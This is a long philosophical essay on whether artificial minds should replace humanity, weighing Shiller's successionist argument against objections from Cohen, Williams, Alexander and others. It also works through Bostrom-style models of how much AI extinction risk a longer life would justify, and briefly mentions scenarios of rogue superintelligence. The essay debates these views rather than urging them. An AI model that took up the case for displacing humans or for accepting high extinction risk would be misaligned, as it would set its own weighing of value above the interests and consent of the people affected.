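Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives and use resources more efficiently. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. Welfare and other goods, such as love, knowledge and achievement, matter equally wherever they occur.
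2. Artificial minds could have these goods.
3. The same land, energy and materials could support far more of these goods in artificial minds than in humans.
4. A world of artificial minds would therefore be better than a world of humans.
5. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively small, even if this changes who will exist.
6. People should therefore let artificial minds replace humanity.

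Shiller imagines people having artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation being much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want to bar anyone from having biological children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

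Shiller's case that artificial lives could be better starts from the faults of human ones. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and their happiness was incidental. They are often cruel, want things they can't have and act against their own interests. Shiller considers ageing perhaps their worst physical flaw. People who hope AI will cure ageing share this complaint, but he doubts that repairing a human body would be as easy as building a mind without its defects. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, while artificial creatures might need much less.

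Some people reply that hardship gives a life depth, so a life without it would be worse. Shiller partly agrees, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. If some failure and frustration improve a life, designers could include them by making artificial creatures that die, gamble or keep failing to find love.

### What people owe to future generations

Shiller also has to explain why people should give anything up for beings who don't exist yet. He begins with the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. His example is polluting the atmosphere for profit. But large changes in how people live also change who has children with whom, and when. Many of those who suffer on a hotter planet would never have been born without the pollution, so if their lives are worth living, the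 pollution has not made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the polluters act wrongly, which suggests that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be.

Shiller then argues that people also have reason to make the future better. A choice that determines who will exist doesn't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. It only settles whether a happier or a less happy population exists, which makes it hard to distinguish harming the future from failing to benefit it. He adds that almost every major policy will have some bad effects in the distant future, so nearly everything would be forbidden if those harms counted and the benefits didn't.

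This second argument proves less than Shiller needs. Benefits have to count for enough to offset the harms that come with them, but it doesn't follow that people should pursue the greatest benefit available. A government can build a railway that does more good than harm without owing anyone the best possible railway. The argument also relies on the claim of a "comparatively small cost". Shiller expects the last humans to live comfortably, but many people would consider it a very large loss to have no grandchildren, or to know that their language and religion would end.

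Shiller extends a principle of the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents choosing among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon. But Savulescu proposed the principle for medical choices in human reproduction, where every option is a human child. Someone could accept it there and still think parents may prefer a human child to a happier machine.

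### Capable minds that feel nothing

An AI could write novels and run an economy without having any experiences. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to make conscious machines, and supports this only with a brief argument that artificial neurons could do whatever natural ones do. Like Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement, this supports the possibility of consciousness more strongly for machines that copy a brain than for other AI systems.

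Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an artificial successor is conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, describe a test for consciousness that Schneider and Turner proposed in 2017. The examiner asks a machine whether it thinks of itself as something more than its physical parts, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. People have written a great deal about souls and reincarnation, so a model trained on their writing could discuss these subjects fluently whether or not it felt anything.

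The moral status of present AI is disputed. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists the belief that today's language models are sentient as a minority view among AI researchers. Field's survey doesn't settle the matter, because its question about moral patients covered future systems as well as current ones.

Lavazza and Vilaça propose a more modest role for artificial successors than Shiller does. They want humanity to continue and would build successors only as insurance, in case climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing beyond Earth has value in itself, the end of life here might be the end of value in the universe. A successor that preserved even part of this value would then be better than nothing.

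One proposal is to build humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, as the robot Klara does in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Its proponents think such robots probably wouldn't be conscious as humans are, and so would keep only part of what makes the present world valuable. But they give two reasons to think some value would remain. The robots might behave morally, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs in the hope of saving a sick girl. They might also restart life from chemicals, or guide the development of simple organisms into new conscious beings.

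In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that much of value would be left without conscious experience. He expects that few people would choose a longer life if they had to spend the extra years like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything they did. They might become brilliant at chess or the piano, or finish a great novel that nobody would consciously read. He finds it equally hard to see the value of a world in which machines like AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself to play chess and Go, made unprecedented advances in every field but no one was there to notice.

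The sleepwalker case is persuasive about what makes a life good for the one living it. It doesn't address the hope that unconscious robots might one day bring back conscious life, which would make them valuable for what they produced. But the robots would have to both try and succeed, and it would be safer to make the successors conscious from the start. Erler himself thinks the case for successors becomes much stronger if they are conscious.

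He also questions whether the successors would work as an insurance policy. If the threat were a rogue superintelligence, it might try to take the computers they ran on. An AI strong enough to protect the successors could presumably have protected humanity too. Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal therefore makes more sense for a slow environmental disaster than for a disaster caused by AI.

### Which human traits the successors would inherit

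The premise that artificial minds could have far more good in their lives depends on what those minds would be like. Shiller assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices, but today's developers do not choose an AI's character one trait at a time. They train it on enormous amounts of human writing, which also records people's vices.

*Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, mentions an experiment in which Mei and colleagues gave AI chatbots a personality questionnaire and behavioural tests of traits such as trust, fairness and willingness to cooperate. GPT-4's results closely resembled those of randomly chosen people from dozens of countries. Lavazza and Vilaça take this as a sign that artificial successors might not be so different from humans. The resemblance is also a reason to doubt that successors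 trained like GPT-4 would be much better than humans.

They suggest that machine learning could help select the traits worth passing on, because people would never agree on a list. But someone would have to decide what the algorithm should look for, and people would disagree about that too. They concede to Glannon that nothing guarantees a much better successor. Robots competing for energy in a hostile environment might also become aggressive, whatever character they started with.

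Scott Alexander considers a different danger in Astral Codex Ten, that a successor could be conscious and still lack much of what people value. He would be more willing to accept AIs as heirs if they were clearly distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of instances of the same model, and a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This matters if friendship, love and argument are worth preserving, because each needs at least two individuals.

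Alexander also hopes that the heirs would care about art, science and philosophy and be curious about the world. Some of these interests would come with almost any goal, since even a machine built only to make paperclips would need physics. But minds with a different sense of individuality might never make art if people make it largely to impress one another, and Alexander suspects that music is an accident of how the human brain developed. Designers who optimised an AI ruthlessly for one task could accidentally remove all of these traits.

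Shiller could accept most of this. He agrees that something would be lost if identical creatures used up all of Earth's resources, however happy they were, and he thinks artificial minds could be far more varied than human ones. He and Alexander differ mainly in what they expect to happen. Shiller asks what people should do if they can choose their successors' traits, whereas Alexander thinks the kind of AI he would trust with the future "won't appear by default". Faggella's criteria for a worthy successor raise the same difficulty.

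### The probability at which replacement breaks even

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity's future would contain 100 units of good, and that a successor civilisation would contain 1,000 units if its members were conscious and none if they were not. If the probability that the successors are conscious is *p*, replacement has an expected value of 1,000*p*. This exceeds 100 when *p* is above 10%, so on the impersonal view replacement is the better bet only above that probability.

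More generally, if conscious successors would have *k* times as much good as humanity, the break-even probability that they are conscious is 1/*k*. If *k* is a million, someone almost certain that the machines would feel nothing would still have to favour replacing humanity with them, as long as they put the chance of consciousness above one in a million. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust calculations that multiply an enormous value by a tiny probability, and the value itself is a guess.

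The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that the successors are conscious and miserable. If *p* is now the probability that they are conscious and happy, and *s* is the probability that their civilisation contains 1,000 units of suffering, replacement is worth 1,000*p* − 1,000*s*. This is better than keeping humanity only if *p* is more than 10 percentage points higher than *s*. With a 40% chance of happiness and a 35% chance of misery, keeping humanity would be better.

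It would also be better to find out whether the machines are conscious before replacing humanity. At *p* = 10%, replacing humanity immediately has an expected value of 100, the same as never doing it. Suppose that people could first run a perfectly reliable test for consciousness and go ahead only if the machines passed. They would have a 10% chance of 1,000 units and a 90% chance of keeping the 100, for an expected value of 190. Even at *p* = 50%, testing first has an expected value of 550, compared with 500 for replacing humanity immediately. No such test exists, so the impersonal view gives a successionist a strong reason to support research on consciousness and wait for the results, unless delay would lose a great deal of value.

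Shiller accepts that small human communities could remain if diversity requires it. At *p* = 50%, leaving them 1% of the resources would lower the expected total only from 500 to 496, assuming that the good each group enjoys is proportional to its resources. The communities would also ensure that someone was still conscious if the machines were not.

On the person-affecting view, only people now alive count, so the sum leaves out both the successors' 1,000 units and the good that future humans would enjoy. Suppose that the living would have 5 of humanity's 100 units. If replacement kills them, they lose all 5 and nothing makes up for it, however likely the machines are to be conscious. If replacement happens as Shiller describes, they keep most of the 5 units. They might lose 1 because they wanted grandchildren, or gain 2 because machines look after them well in old age. Whether replacement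 is worthwhile then depends on these gains and losses, and *p* matters only if the living care whether their heirs are conscious.

The person-affecting view may give only limited support to someone who wants humanity to continue. It supports protecting everyone now alive but gives no weight to the humans who would come later, so if the living were content to be the last generation, it would give no reason to object. The non-identity problem is also most severe for this view, because if only the living count, leaving a ruined planet to people who would not otherwise have existed wrongs nobody. Shiller calls the idea that people owe future generations little an extreme view with few adherents.

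A compromise is to count the good of everyone not yet alive, human or artificial, at a discount. If it counts for a tenth as much as the good of the living, humanity's future is worth 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 units and a replacement that kills everyone is worth 100*p, so the break-even probability rises only from 10% to 14.5%. Moderate favouritism towards people now alive makes little difference because they enjoy such a small share of the good at stake. If the good of those not yet alive counts for a hundredth as much, the break-even probability is about 60%. At about half of one percent, even certainty that the successors are conscious would not make up for killing the living.

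### Keeping what already exists

In all these sums, people are containers of welfare, so losing one does no harm if another holds more. Few people think this way about anyone they love. Parents whose daughter has died would not feel that the birth of a happier girl next door made up for her death.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen generalised this reaction by defending a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates this bias with the Great Pyramid. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and building on the same spot. The new pyramid would be better, yet it seems reasonable to refuse, because the old one already exists and deserves to be kept.

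Cohen also thought that people could value a thing because of their relationship to it. A family may keep a battered dining table because a grandfather built it, even though they could buy a better one. Cohen applied both ideas to human beings. One reason to preserve them is the kind of value they have, and another is "that they are us". He would not have wanted to remove all of humanity's bad traits, because he thought some of them were part of the whole that people cherish.

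Cohen's objection is better than the ones Shiller answers. Shiller looks for some feature of humans that machines could not have, finds only naturalness, and reasonably calls it arbitrary to treat that as a chief virtue. Cohen's objection doesn't depend on humans having such a feature. People would have a reason not to knock down the Great Pyramid even if an exact duplicate existed.

Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh this reason, and thought that people should then mourn what they had lost. His view therefore increases the gain needed to justify replacement. If humanity counted for three times as much as its welfare alone would justify, because it already exists, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 10% to 30%.

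Critics suspect that Cohen's view is only status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, presented as a principle. If happy machines had inhabited Earth for a million years and were considering whether to make way for humans, Cohen's reasoning would support keeping the machines. Anyone who would still prefer humans needs a reason other than defending existing value.

However strong this reasoning is, it counts much more against succession than against longer life. Pugh and colleagues point out that normal ageing destroys abilities people value, including memory, movement and the senses. Treatments that slow ageing would preserve these abilities, so someone who wants to preserve the people who already exist could support such treatments and still oppose replacing humanity.

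### Partiality towards humans

A preference for humans could also be a form of loyalty. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. They are important to other humans, and he finds it unsurprising that this affects how people treat one another. When people hear that humans are in a burning building, they send help without first checking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are.

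Samuel similarly writes in Vox that value is "always value to someone" and that people are valuable to themselves. If she and Williams are right, Faggella's "cosmic questions" and Sutton's point of view of the universe cannot settle whether humans should give way, because the universe has no preference. But conscious successors would also be valuable to themselves, so Samuel's principle leaves open how humans should weigh their own good against the good of other minds.

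Opponents of Williams call his position speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the term, defined it as a bias in favour of one's own species and against others, according to *Science and Speciesism*. Singer compares it to racism, but Williams answers that racists who had to defend themselves invented further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, because skin colour plainly had nothing to do with who should vote. People who rescue someone because "it's a human being", he argues, do not seem to need a further reason.

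Williams also imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of some of their peculiarities. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, and thinks the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species without confusion. The case is more like a handover to a kindly AI than an invasion. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question that Williams thought would remain if hostile aliens attacked, "Which side are you on?", which Musk says he also asked Page.

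Williams was just as critical of the alternative. Singer and other utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, often imagine an ideal observer who cares equally about all suffering everywhere. Williams thought that feeling all that suffering for even a few seconds would be unendurable, and that anyone who truly acted on it would annihilate the planet. Shiller takes a similar idea seriously, saying in a footnote that it is about as plausible to eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, partly because wild animals suffer so much.

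Pugh and colleagues test Williams's view by varying who is trapped in a burning building. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, far fewer people would think that rescuers must do everything they can to save them. If rescuers must choose between a permanently unconscious human and a friendly, intelligent alien, Pugh and colleagues think they should save the alien. This suggests that people usually respond more to a victim's mind than to its species. If the human and the alien are both conscious and intelligent, however, they find it plausible that a rescuer may choose the human.

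One view is that partiality towards humanity may be legitimate but gives only weak reasons, which apply after people have met their duties to every being with the relevant kind of mind. Such partiality could justify choosing humans over equally valuable machines, but would give little reason to choose them over machines with ten times as much good in their lives. This is disputed, and *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Savulescu's and Singer's criticisms.

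Partiality seems easier to justify when the question is what people must give up than when it is whom they should rescue. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education even if the money would do ten times as much good for strangers, and he doesn't have to believe that she is worth more than they are. Similarly, humans could decline to make way for artificial minds while admitting that those minds would be better.

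### Speciesism, children and human change

Of the several replies available to defenders of replacement, the charge of speciesism is the most effective when conscious AIs already exist. *A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that anyone who would treat AIs as property, or stop them from pursuing their own goals, must give an ethical reason beyond the fact that they are not human. If an AI could suffer, it would be hard to justify ignoring its suffering because it was made of silicon. But equal concern for comparable interests also protects humans. Their interest in staying alive would count as much as any machine's, and dismissing it because the machines were superior would be no less speciesist.

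A second reply compares AIs with children. People accept that their children will replace them and usually hope they will have better lives. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making artificial offspring could add meaning to human lives, partly because human-like lives would continue after people now alive have died. Even on the person-affecting view, this is a reason to create such beings, since it benefits the people who create them. It does not require humans to disappear. Parents die because they grow old, not because their children need them to. The comparison fits Shiller's gradual replacement fairly well but a violent takeover very badly.

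Humans will change even without artificial successors. Samuel notes that "human" has never been a static category, and that the food people grew after inventing farming reshaped their jaws. Sauchelli asks why the "us" in warnings that AI may kill us all could not include superintelligent AI systems. If people would accept descendants a million years from now who were no longer *Homo sapiens*, they cannot care most about belonging to the species.

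Something else would have to connect them to those descendants. Pugh and colleagues suggest that partiality towards humanity might rest on a shared biological and cultural history. An AI trained on human writing has no part in the biological history, but it has some connection to the cultural one, as the researcher on the hotel balcony told Samuel. Someone loyal to humanity for this reason may have to extend a little of that loyalty to AI. Still, letting everyone who had lived in a culture die out would be a strange way to show loyalty to it.

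### Mattering, mattering more and the right to displace

People discussing succession often conflate three claims: that AI minds could matter morally, that they could matter more than humans, and that displacing humans is therefore permissible. Each is harder to defend than the one before, and evidence that AIs could matter does not establish the other two.

If AI minds could matter, developers have a reason to avoid making them suffer. Someone can accept this and still want humans to flourish forever. The idea that AIs could matter more than humans could mean that a civilisation of AIs would contain more good in total, as in the example with 1,000 units, or that each AI would have a stronger claim to help or protection than a human. The total could be far larger because there were more AIs, even if each one had the same claim as a person.

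Neither meaning implies that humans may be pushed aside. Suppose a widow lives alone in a large house, and a family of ten would gain ten times as much happiness from it as she would lose. Every member of the family matters, but they still may not throw her out, because she has a right to her home that doesn't depend on who would enjoy it most.

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion with a story about an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than humans, but he bets that even Page would side with humanity. Alexander does not think this would be speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to not want English colonists to wipe them out. He bases his answer on rights to life, liberty and property, and adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing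 to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace people by force.

A strict utilitarian would reject the appeal to rights and compare only total wellbeing. That position is consistent, but it would also justify killing humans to make room for slightly happier humans, provided the gain outweighed the harm and fear involved. Few successionists openly defend such consequences.

Shiller's argument is more limited, because he rules out replacing humanity against the wishes of people now alive. Most of them would presumably have to be persuaded first, since polls find that large majorities oppose even building superhuman AI without proof that it is safe. A company that builds superintelligence while accepting a serious risk that it will kill everyone has not asked them, so it could not use his argument to defend that risk, even if the company were certain that the machines would be conscious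 and happy.

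## Models of how much risk a longer life would justify

Someone who wants a longer life might accept some risk of disaster to get it, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation. A few philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk of human extinction people should accept for longer lives. Their answers differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about whose lives to count and how to value additional years.

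### Safety and speed in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, although he argued that every year of delay in developing advanced technology means many worthwhile lives never happen. Such technology, he reasoned, could support a vast number of happy people across the reachable universe.

Suppose that a civilisation could flourish for a billion years after spreading through space, and that every year would be equally good. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the expected value by a hundredth of that total. On the impersonal view, it would therefore be worth waiting up to 10 million years to remove that percentage point.

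People now alive can't wait that long. About 170,000 of them die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, so concern for the living makes speed matter, which it hardly does on the impersonal view.

### Jones on growth and extinction

According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and most of that work weighs the risk against economic growth. In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), for example, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. As Bostrom summarises the results, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

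An example with invented numbers shows how both results arise. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 8% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value the 8% gain more than avoiding the 1% risk, which stops being true when they value a year of life at more than eight times a year's consumption. If they start out valuing it at five times, running the AI is worthwhile at first.

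If the benefit of an extra dollar halves whenever income doubles, people reach that point after about 37 years. By then they are 20 times as rich and have taken a total extinction risk of 31%. If the benefit instead falls to a quarter, they reach that point after only five years, when they are 50% richer and have taken a total risk of 5%.

Longer life can justify more risk, even for people who want no more income, because it gives them more time to enjoy what they have. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, people would live longer on average as long as the total risk of AI killing them was below 50%. Many people would value the later years less than the earlier ones, which would lower the risk they would accept, but it could still be far above 5%.

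The same economic reasoning can support either slower or faster growth. Bostrom notes that Jones argued in 2016 that life and safety become more valuable relative to consumption as societies get richer, so slowing growth can be best. Leopold Aschenbrenner used this mechanism in 2020 to argue for faster growth. In his model, humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

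### The thresholds of 97% and 33%

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

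If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. At a risk of 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years.

No experiment has shown that anyone can stop ageing, so Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to a remaining 40. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, those 60 years would be worth 120 ordinary ones, and the threshold would rise to 66.7%.

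### How long to wait

Even if launching now is better than never launching, it may be better still to wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, each person has a constant yearly risk of death *m*₀ before the launch, which falls to *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*). A person's expected remaining life is then

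*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/*m*₁ years the person could then expect to live.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. If the current risk is *p*, another year lowers it by about *kp*, which gives everyone that much more chance of living 1/*m*₁ years. They also get the extra year of ordinary life. But each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The gains and losses balance when

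*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Setting the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the same answer. People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch.

If *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and the risk falls by 10% a year, then *k* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105 and the best level of risk is about 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years to fall to that level, which matches Bostrom's table of waiting times.

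At the start, waiting a year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points, which adds 70 years to each person's expected life (5% of 1,400). Waiting also gives each person a 2.5% chance of missing a launch that has a 50% chance of success, which subtracts 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, the gain and the loss are each about 28 years.

The best wait is short when safety improves either very quickly or very slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, people should wait only 1.7 years, because most of the danger is gone by then. If it falls by 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because too many people would die while waiting. A commenter who recoded the model found one wrong entry in the table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4, which the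 formula confirms.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount future years at 3% a year, the discount rate is added to *k* and *m*₀ in the denominator of the formula. The best level of risk then falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the wait when risk starts at 50% grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. The 97% threshold depends on valuing a year in the distant future almost as much as next year. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%.

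People may discount the future because they might not live to see it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a standard economic model in which mortality alone produces discounting. Bostrom counts deaths separately, so his 3% discount rate represents pure impatience. Someone who thinks a good year is equally valuable whenever it comes should leave that rate out.

Life might also be better after a successful launch. If it were twice as good, the wait in the discounted model would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7. Further improvements have less and less effect, because a better life after the launch makes it more important both to launch safely and to live until then. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should not launch until the risk had fallen to about 34%.

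Risk aversion lengthens the wait further. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He therefore values *x* years of life at *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose their value. His main figure for γ, 0.26, comes from studies in health economics. With that γ, a person would accept the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining life by at least 2.55.

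The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch immediately |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | Launch immediately | 6.7 years | Launch immediately |
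| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom thinks his basic result still holds after these changes because most of the waits remain short. That is fair when safety improves by 10% a year or more. But when it improves by only 1% a year, a modest change in how people value the future lengthens the wait before launch from zero to 29 years.

He also assumes mild risk aversion. In the simplest model without discounting, it lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who thought 1,400 years was just twice as good as 40 would refuse any risk above 50%.

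The risk can still be high after a short wait. In the version of the model with risk aversion, if the chance that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is still 20.6% at the recommended launch.

### Differences in age and fortune

The choice looks very different to the old and the young, which an average of 40 remaining years obscures. In the basic model, someone with 10 years left has a 10% yearly risk of death and should want a launch once the danger falls to about 48%. If the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that takes four months. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years, until the danger is about 13%. The real gap is probably wider, because the model assumes a constant risk of death, whereas a healthy 20-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next decade or two.

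Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. If policymakers give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, they should favour an earlier launch. He thinks people's concerns for their loved ones roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier launch for hers.

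Bostrom also considers the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. The old would then have almost nothing to gain from superintelligence and the young would have decades to lose, so the best launch date would be much later. He rejects this view because he thinks people associate great age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

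The study is good evidence that very old people value the months they have left, but it doesn't show that they want to live for centuries. The median ideal lifespan in the 2013 Pew poll was only 90 years. If many people think that a life can become complete, after which more years add little, an average that counts their thousandth year as much as any other will overstate how much risk they would accept.

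Bostrom also worries that if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to need superintelligence soon, each new group might postpone the launch again. The basic model avoids endless postponement because it recommends launching once the risk falls to 18.6%, whatever the date. A commenter thought the model would lead to repeated delays, since anyone who ran it a year later would again find that they should wait, but the risk would have fallen by then, so the remaining wait would be shorter.

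### Reaching AGI fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He therefore distinguishes the time until developers can deploy AGI from any deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

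At these rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause would cut a 50% risk to about 26%. Another five years at the 5% rate would lower it only to about 20%, and almost 12% of the people alive when those five years began would die before they ended. In this scenario, launching after 1.3 years is the best option in Bostrom's model.

Delay is less worthwhile before AGI exists than after, because people die at the same rate while safety improves more slowly. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the risk is now 50%, and safety work cuts it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If developers could speed up as much as they liked, they should build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, however, they should take the full five years and then pause for another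 2.2.

Bostrom also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Developers would launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it lets developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. The tests help only if developers are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

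The advice to hurry depends on the pause taking place and on the burst of safety progress, whose speed Bostrom assumed rather than measured. If developers in the five-year example rushed to AGI and then could not pause, they would launch at a risk of 50%. Taking the full five years would have lowered the risk to about 39%, even without a pause.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. But he estimates that any such lead is only a few months, which is probably too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement between companies or government action.

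Bostrom sees many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early to be useful, move the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. These worries are reasonable, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, and the formal models leave them out.

### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

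A commenter on the version of the paper that Bostrom posted online imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, the same as in the gamble at the 97% threshold, so the simplest model prefers the deal to leaving everyone with 40 years. Bostrom notes in the paper that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people who die.

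Bostrom replied that saying the model makes a 97% risk acceptable would be misleading. The model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and his later models include considerations that it ignores. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the totals match. The deal would also give people radically unequal lives, which many consider bad in itself.

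These replies explain why the deal could be worse than the gamble, but the commenter pointed out that the gamble is worse in another way, because a failed launch would leave nobody, while the deal would leave about 240 million people to have children and rebuild. The objection also applies to the later models, which often recommend launching at a risk of about 20%. A company that knowingly took such a risk would also be doing more than allowing technology to progress.

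Bostrom's calculations assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If only 1% of people did and the rest still had 40 years left, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and any risk below about 25% would be acceptable under the simplest model. But 99% of people would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom treats the question of who would benefit most as outside the scope of his paper.

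Other commenters objected that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models don't include such an outcome. Including one would lower the risk people should accept, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad the outcome is.

### Longer life without superintelligence

Ordinary medicine might also lengthen life while people waited. If it doubled average remaining life to 80 years, then under the basic formula it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to 10%, instead of 18.6%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 15.

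Bostrom accepts the principle. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live until then. He also models a world in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available, before anyone deploys it. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause increases from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

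Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. One commenter thought this a glaring omission in a paper that models safety progress in such detail, and noted that it doesn't mention cryonics. Bostrom replied that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks there is at least a "somewhat decent chance" that present methods can preserve people successfully, but hardly anyone uses them. He added that longevity research has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

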